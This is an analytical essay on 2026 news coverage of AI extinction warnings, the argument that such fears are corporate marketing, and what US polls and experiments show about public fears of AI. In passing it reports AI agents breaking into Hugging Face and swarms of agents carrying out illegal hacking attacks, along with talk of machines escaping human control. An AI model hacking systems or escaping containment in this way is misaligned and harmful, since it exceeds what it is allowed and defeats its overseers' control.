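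In September 2026, reporters still relied on people from AI companies, but those people were now warning about AI's dangers. On 14 September, according to Fox News, NBC's *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" and said that leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. The next day, ABC's *World News Tonight* led with President Trump's rejection of the warnings. Its anchor, David Muir, said "a former AI researcher" had estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. That estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. ABC seems to have confused him with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned.

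The studies described here cover articles only up to 2024, so they cannot show whether stories about extinction came to dominate the news in 2026. They also count a short item in the business pages the same as the first story on the evening news. Extinction could remain a small share of AI coverage and still be what most viewers remember, if it leads the most-watched programmes.

Campaign groups are another source. Much of the extinction debate grew out of a fairly small community of researchers, bloggers and nonprofits, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The community has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Critics say the media present people from this community as experts with no ties to it. The Fortune headline about Anthony Aguirre, for example, called him a physics professor without mentioning the institute he runs. Bode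 similarly complains that interviewers did not ask Coxon whom he had voted for, although Coxon went on Fox News and praised Trump's deal-making.

Readers should know when a speaker runs a campaign, just as they should know when one owns shares. But the community's influence doesn't account for all the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had long careers in mainstream AI research before they spoke about extinction. A belief's origin also doesn't show whether it is true. Coxon's politics, for instance, have little bearing on whether companies can control their agents.

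### The charge that fear is marketing

Many critics think the warnings are a way to sell AI. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) make much the same argument.

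The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* describes how warnings about AI can promote the companies that issue them. In 2019 OpenAI said that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. It later released the full model, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and publicised the decision with a slick video while preparing to sell shares to the public. The article cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. A company that admits a danger may therefore seem more honest about everything else.

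Some AI companies accuse each other of using fear as marketing. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that Sam Altman called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Not long afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it.

A second version of the charge is that companies stoke fear to influence regulation. Atal Ahmadzai argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that corporations are orchestrating a panic to invite rules that protect existing power rather than the public. Bode expects protectionist laws that favour the largest companies. The Indian Express article, by contrast, says that warnings such as the 2023 pause letter were meant to keep governments out and let the industry regulate itself. Companies could want different things at different times, but if critics treat both new rules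 and the absence of rules as proof of the plot, no outcome could count against it. Their case would be stronger if they named a particular rule and showed who would gain from it.

The GPT-2 case shows that a company can overstate a danger, but later warnings may still be accurate. Mythos is a better test of such warnings because outsiders could examine it. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The warning about Mythos had a basis, and it was also useful publicity.

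Frightening claims about AI may not help companies sell it. Fast Company argues that the warnings may be damaging the companies' brands, and cites a poll in which 57% of respondents said AI's potential benefits were not worth the risks. Investors may react differently from customers, though, because a claim that puts off the public could still persuade an investor that the technology is powerful.

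The critics have a harder time explaining employees who resigned, such as Jan Leike and Coxon. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had vested. Bode replies that Coxon had already made a small fortune, and that after four months at Anthropic he offered no evidence that software was about to kill everyone. Coxon's wealth makes his sacrifice seem smaller, but it doesn't explain how he would profit from the warning. The objection about evidence is fair as far as it goes, because a resignation shows only what someone believes. But Bode also says that Coxon mainly feared software that had become sentient, and the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't require sentience.

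Events led some journalists to take warnings about AI more seriously. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a Russian review of the world's press, quotes a writer for Der Spiegel who would have dismissed the warnings as "PR through fear" six months earlier. Since then, swarms of agents had carried out illegal hacking attacks, and independent experts had written alarming reports about them. The review also quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that warnings from the companies' own staff are evidence that the risks could be colossal.

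When a company has a motive to exaggerate, there is good reason to look for evidence from outside the company, such as an independent investigation, and for actions that require it to give something up. OpenAI delayed a product it had planned to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An executive gives up very little by talking about extinction in an interview. The marketing theory explains some executives' statements quite well, but not the resignations or the break-in at Hugging Face.

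The critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, including to workers and the environment. Nielsen attributes a similar argument to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls this kind of journalism the "AI panic". The figures up to 2024 offer little evidence that this happened across the press as a whole, because Allaham and colleagues found societal risks in seven times as many articles as existential risks. The environment did get very little coverage, but existential risk took up too small a share to be the main reason.

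## What people fear, and how far news coverage explains it

Pollsters questioned thousands of Americans in September and October 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the pollsters asked different questions.

### How many people fear extinction

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That total includes 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington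 Post and Ipsos, only 33% said there was a "high risk" of extinction.

The three polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably be very concerned about it without calling the risk high. Because Quinnipiac used the words "could potentially", people could also express concern about something they think unlikely. The shares of people who gave the strongest answers were 38%, 37% and 33%. About a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious danger, and another quarter to a third seem to be worried about it, but less so.

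Poll results depend as much on the answers offered as on the question. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer a slowdown if it were offered.

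Asking people about extinction puts the idea in their heads. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which polled more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, let people explain in their own words why they considered AI unsafe. Their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it isn't controlled and regulated enough. People might answer differently after the events of 2026, but the result suggests that many who say yes to a question about extinction usually worry about something else.

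Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it.

The most useful comparison comes from the October poll, because its pollsters asked the same people about several dangers in the same words. The Pulse of NH gives these results:

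| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Extinction comes last, though a one-in-three share is still remarkable for something so extreme.

People can answer all these questions without having heard of alignment, hallucination or recursive self-improvement. In March 2026, 45% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, but this self-rating does not show how many could explain any of the three terms.

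### False information and misplaced trust

The fear closest to hallucination is that AI gives wrong answers. In the same March poll of 1,397 adults, 76% said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about. Low trust doesn't necessarily indicate fear, since a person who uses a chatbot and checks its answers might also say "only some of the time".

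Trust had hardly changed since April 2025, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that hallucinations had become less common. Users rarely learn a model's error rate, so they may judge models by mistakes they remember, such as the fictitious cases cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, even after the models improve.

Other polls don't separate a model's mistakes from deliberate deception. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in June and July 2026, 51% of Americans expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online over the next ten years, and 12% expected it to help. Someone who chose "harm" could have been thinking of chatbots that invent facts or of people who use AI to make fake videos. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) finds that many Americans struggle to work out what is true as AI spreads, which is a broader problem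 than hallucination.

People also worry about relying too much on AI. Sixty-two percent see a high risk that people will lose the ability to decide for themselves, which could happen even if the AI were always right. Many want a person involved however accurate the AI is. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven better than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both the AI and a human, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

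### Misuse and loss of control

Alignment is harder to find in the polls, where the closest question is whether AI will act against people on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most Americans worry about this, but even more worry about people using AI to do harm. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI against humanity and 33% about autonomous agents.

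A forced choice doesn't show how many people fear each danger, since anyone worried about both has to pick one. But CBS News found the same ranking without forcing a choice, so the ranking doesn't depend on the format. It also means that success at intent alignment would only partly reassure the public, because a model that does what its user wants can still help a criminal.

The 73% who see a high risk of AI hacking could have been thinking of attacks directed by a person or attacks by AI acting on its own. The question did not specify which, and by October many people had heard about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

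In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. These answers are about priorities, and people can want a safeguard without expecting the harm it is meant to prevent. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. This result comes closest to a fear of runaway improvement, but someone could think AI is developing too fast because of layoffs or new data centres, and the question was not specifically about AI that improves itself.

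### Jobs, privacy and politics

Some of the most common fears, such as job losses, fit none of the three terms. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 70% of respondents said AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete.

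Annenberg's researchers asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61%) and employment (58%). Privacy also ranked above jobs in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, an April poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63% thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation. Either harm could occur without an alignment problem, for example if an employer replaces staff with an AI agent that does exactly what the employer wants.

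Many people also distrust AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI for scientific and medical advances.

Fear of AI was already common in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears before it ranked near the top in 2026. That year "AI harming the political process" came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, with 49.7%. Popular Science wrongly reported that this was the first year the researchers had asked about AI, which would have ruled out comparison with earlier years. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 46.8% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, and *The Chapman Survey of American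 Fears Wave 11* (2025) found that 49.2% were, placing that fear 17th.

According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, that fear was still in the top 25 in 2026 but below the top ten. Its score must have been below the 49.7% in seventh place, so it either fell or rose by less than half a point. The two fears in the top ten that were not on the 2024 list were about politics and the economy.

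The two AI fears also ranked high partly because other fears had declined. Fear of corrupt officials, which always comes first, fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of another world war fell from 55.3% to 51.9%. In 2025 the tenth most common fear stood at 52.7%, so neither AI fear would have made that year's top ten. The survey shows that about half of Americans fear what AI will do to politics and the economy, but it doesn't show that this fear suddenly grew. Chapman's researchers collected the data in the spring, before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings that followed it.

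### Whether people have become more afraid

Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are better evidence of change. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a question about AI's impact on society that Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March 2026.

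| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in June 2026 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Fewer US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
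| Negative impact on the US within ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

People had become clearly more pessimistic about AI by March 2026, but there is little sign that pessimism rose further after that. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people telling Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4. On balance, more of the increase came from people who had been undecided than from people who had been optimistic.

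The harm figure went from 55% in March to 53% in September, despite the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings that followed. Samples of this size can miss a change of up to about 5 points, so opinion may have moved a little in either direction, but a jump as large as the previous year's would have been obvious. The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could also be chance if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277.

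Annenberg's figures allow a stricter test because 1,241 people answered both rounds. Their views of AI's overall impact did not change significantly over the four months, but opposition to data centres in their area rose by 12 points.

A person who hears that AI might kill everyone in ten years may not change their mind about whether it is useful in daily life, so fear of extinction could have grown in September without affecting the harm-or-good answers. Quinnipiac's March release puts concern about AI in general at 80% but gives no figure for concern about human survival, so the two polls cannot show whether fear of extinction grew.

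An older poll suggests that many Americans had at least accepted the danger by 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters that July for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. Three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The question was worded differently from those in the 2026 polls, but the result makes it unlikely that Coxon and Amodei introduced most Americans to this fear.

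Identical wording does not make two polls comparable if they survey different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70% of voters in the July 2023 poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates who read the same sentence in 2024 agreed. The gap could come from the year, the students' views or the survey setting.

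### What experiments show

Polls can track opinion through a month of alarming news, but separating the effect of the news from that of other events takes an experiment in which researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms or as beneficial, and then said how worried they were about different dangers.

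The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, so coverage can affect fear. But they did not make participants less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried them more than extinction throughout the study. This is direct evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. In a University of Zurich article on the study, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

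The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Its author objects to the phrase but thinks it makes the finding more credible, since any bias Hoes had would have been against the warnings.

Participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments do not show the effect of months of coverage. People might forget the headlines within days, or repeated exposure might have a larger effect. The result also applies only to private worry. A front page has room for only a few stories and a parliament has time for only a few bills, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there even if people can worry about all of them at once.

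Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners do better to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline can make people more worried about extinction without getting them to act.

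The evidence on human-like language is less direct. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) compares answers about "sentient" AI in one 2023 survey with answers about all AI in another, and finds more concern about sentient AI. But "sentient" changes the subject as well as the tone, because a machine with feelings would differ from today's chatbots. Some of the concern was also for the machines' own welfare. So the comparison does not show that readers become more afraid when they read that ChatGPT "admitted" something.

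The same problem arises with films. Theusch's remark about *Terminator* could mean that the film caused his fear, or that it gave him an image for a fear he got elsewhere.

### How much the coverage explains

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But the number of stories about a danger is a poor guide to how many people believe in it. In July 2023 most voters already thought AI could threaten humanity, although fewer than 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected from 2022 to 2024 mentioned existential risk. A few prominent stories, such as Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, may have been enough to raise this concern. Decades of films had also made the idea familiar, and the pollster's question brought it to mind.

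Coverage is hard to separate from real events, because nearly everyone who knows that the agents broke into Hugging Face learned it from the news. But journalists choose what to emphasize. They could blame the same incident on one company's poor containment or present it as the first sign of machines escaping human control, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the second version would raise fear of catastrophe more.

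Expert warnings reach the public in the same way, but people also judge who is giving them. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Both results make sense if people think executives believe their own warnings but don't trust them to deal with the danger. Distrust can even make a warning more frightening, because those giving it are also in charge of the technology.

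This distrust predates the alarm of 2026. In the July 2023 poll, 82% of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The distrust may also help explain why people fear misuse by humans more than autonomous agents, and why the highest-ranked AI fear in Chapman's survey was about politics, in a country where corrupt officials are the greatest fear every year.

Personal experience is another possible influence. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month saw its impact on the country as positive, and 29% saw it as negative. Among those who had not used it at all, 9% were positive and 54% negative. Familiarity may reassure people, but it is at least as likely that people who dislike AI avoid it. Heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to expect harm to employment (57% and 58%). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial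 Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. If using AI makes people less afraid, something else outweighed that effect.

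In the March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it than those who said they knew hardly anything (50% compared with 31%). They were also more likely to be very excited (12% compared with 3%). Knowledge may lead to stronger feelings of both kinds, or people with strong feelings may read more about the subject.

Differences between countries have several possible explanations. A KPMG study published in February 2023, cited by Axios, found that confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI was 45% in the United Kingdom, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States, but 70% in India and 86% in China. Piper and Pearman later found that AI coverage was much more negative in North America than in China or India. Negative coverage could reduce confidence, but journalists may also write more critically where people already distrust institutions.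 People in China may also be less willing to criticise their government to a pollster.

Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation than extinction stories for the rise in pessimism up to March 2026. Over the same 11 months, the share of Americans who expected harm grew by 11 points and the share who expected fewer job opportunities grew by 14. The share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. These increases came before most of the events that put extinction on the evening news. However, the correlation does not prove that worry about jobs caused the pessimism, and people also learn about layoffs from the news.

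The experiments make it likely that the September coverage affected fear of extinction itself, but the size of the effect is unknown. Repeating Quinnipiac's survival question after several months without a major incident or warning would give a first indication of how much of the 73% was a reaction to the news.
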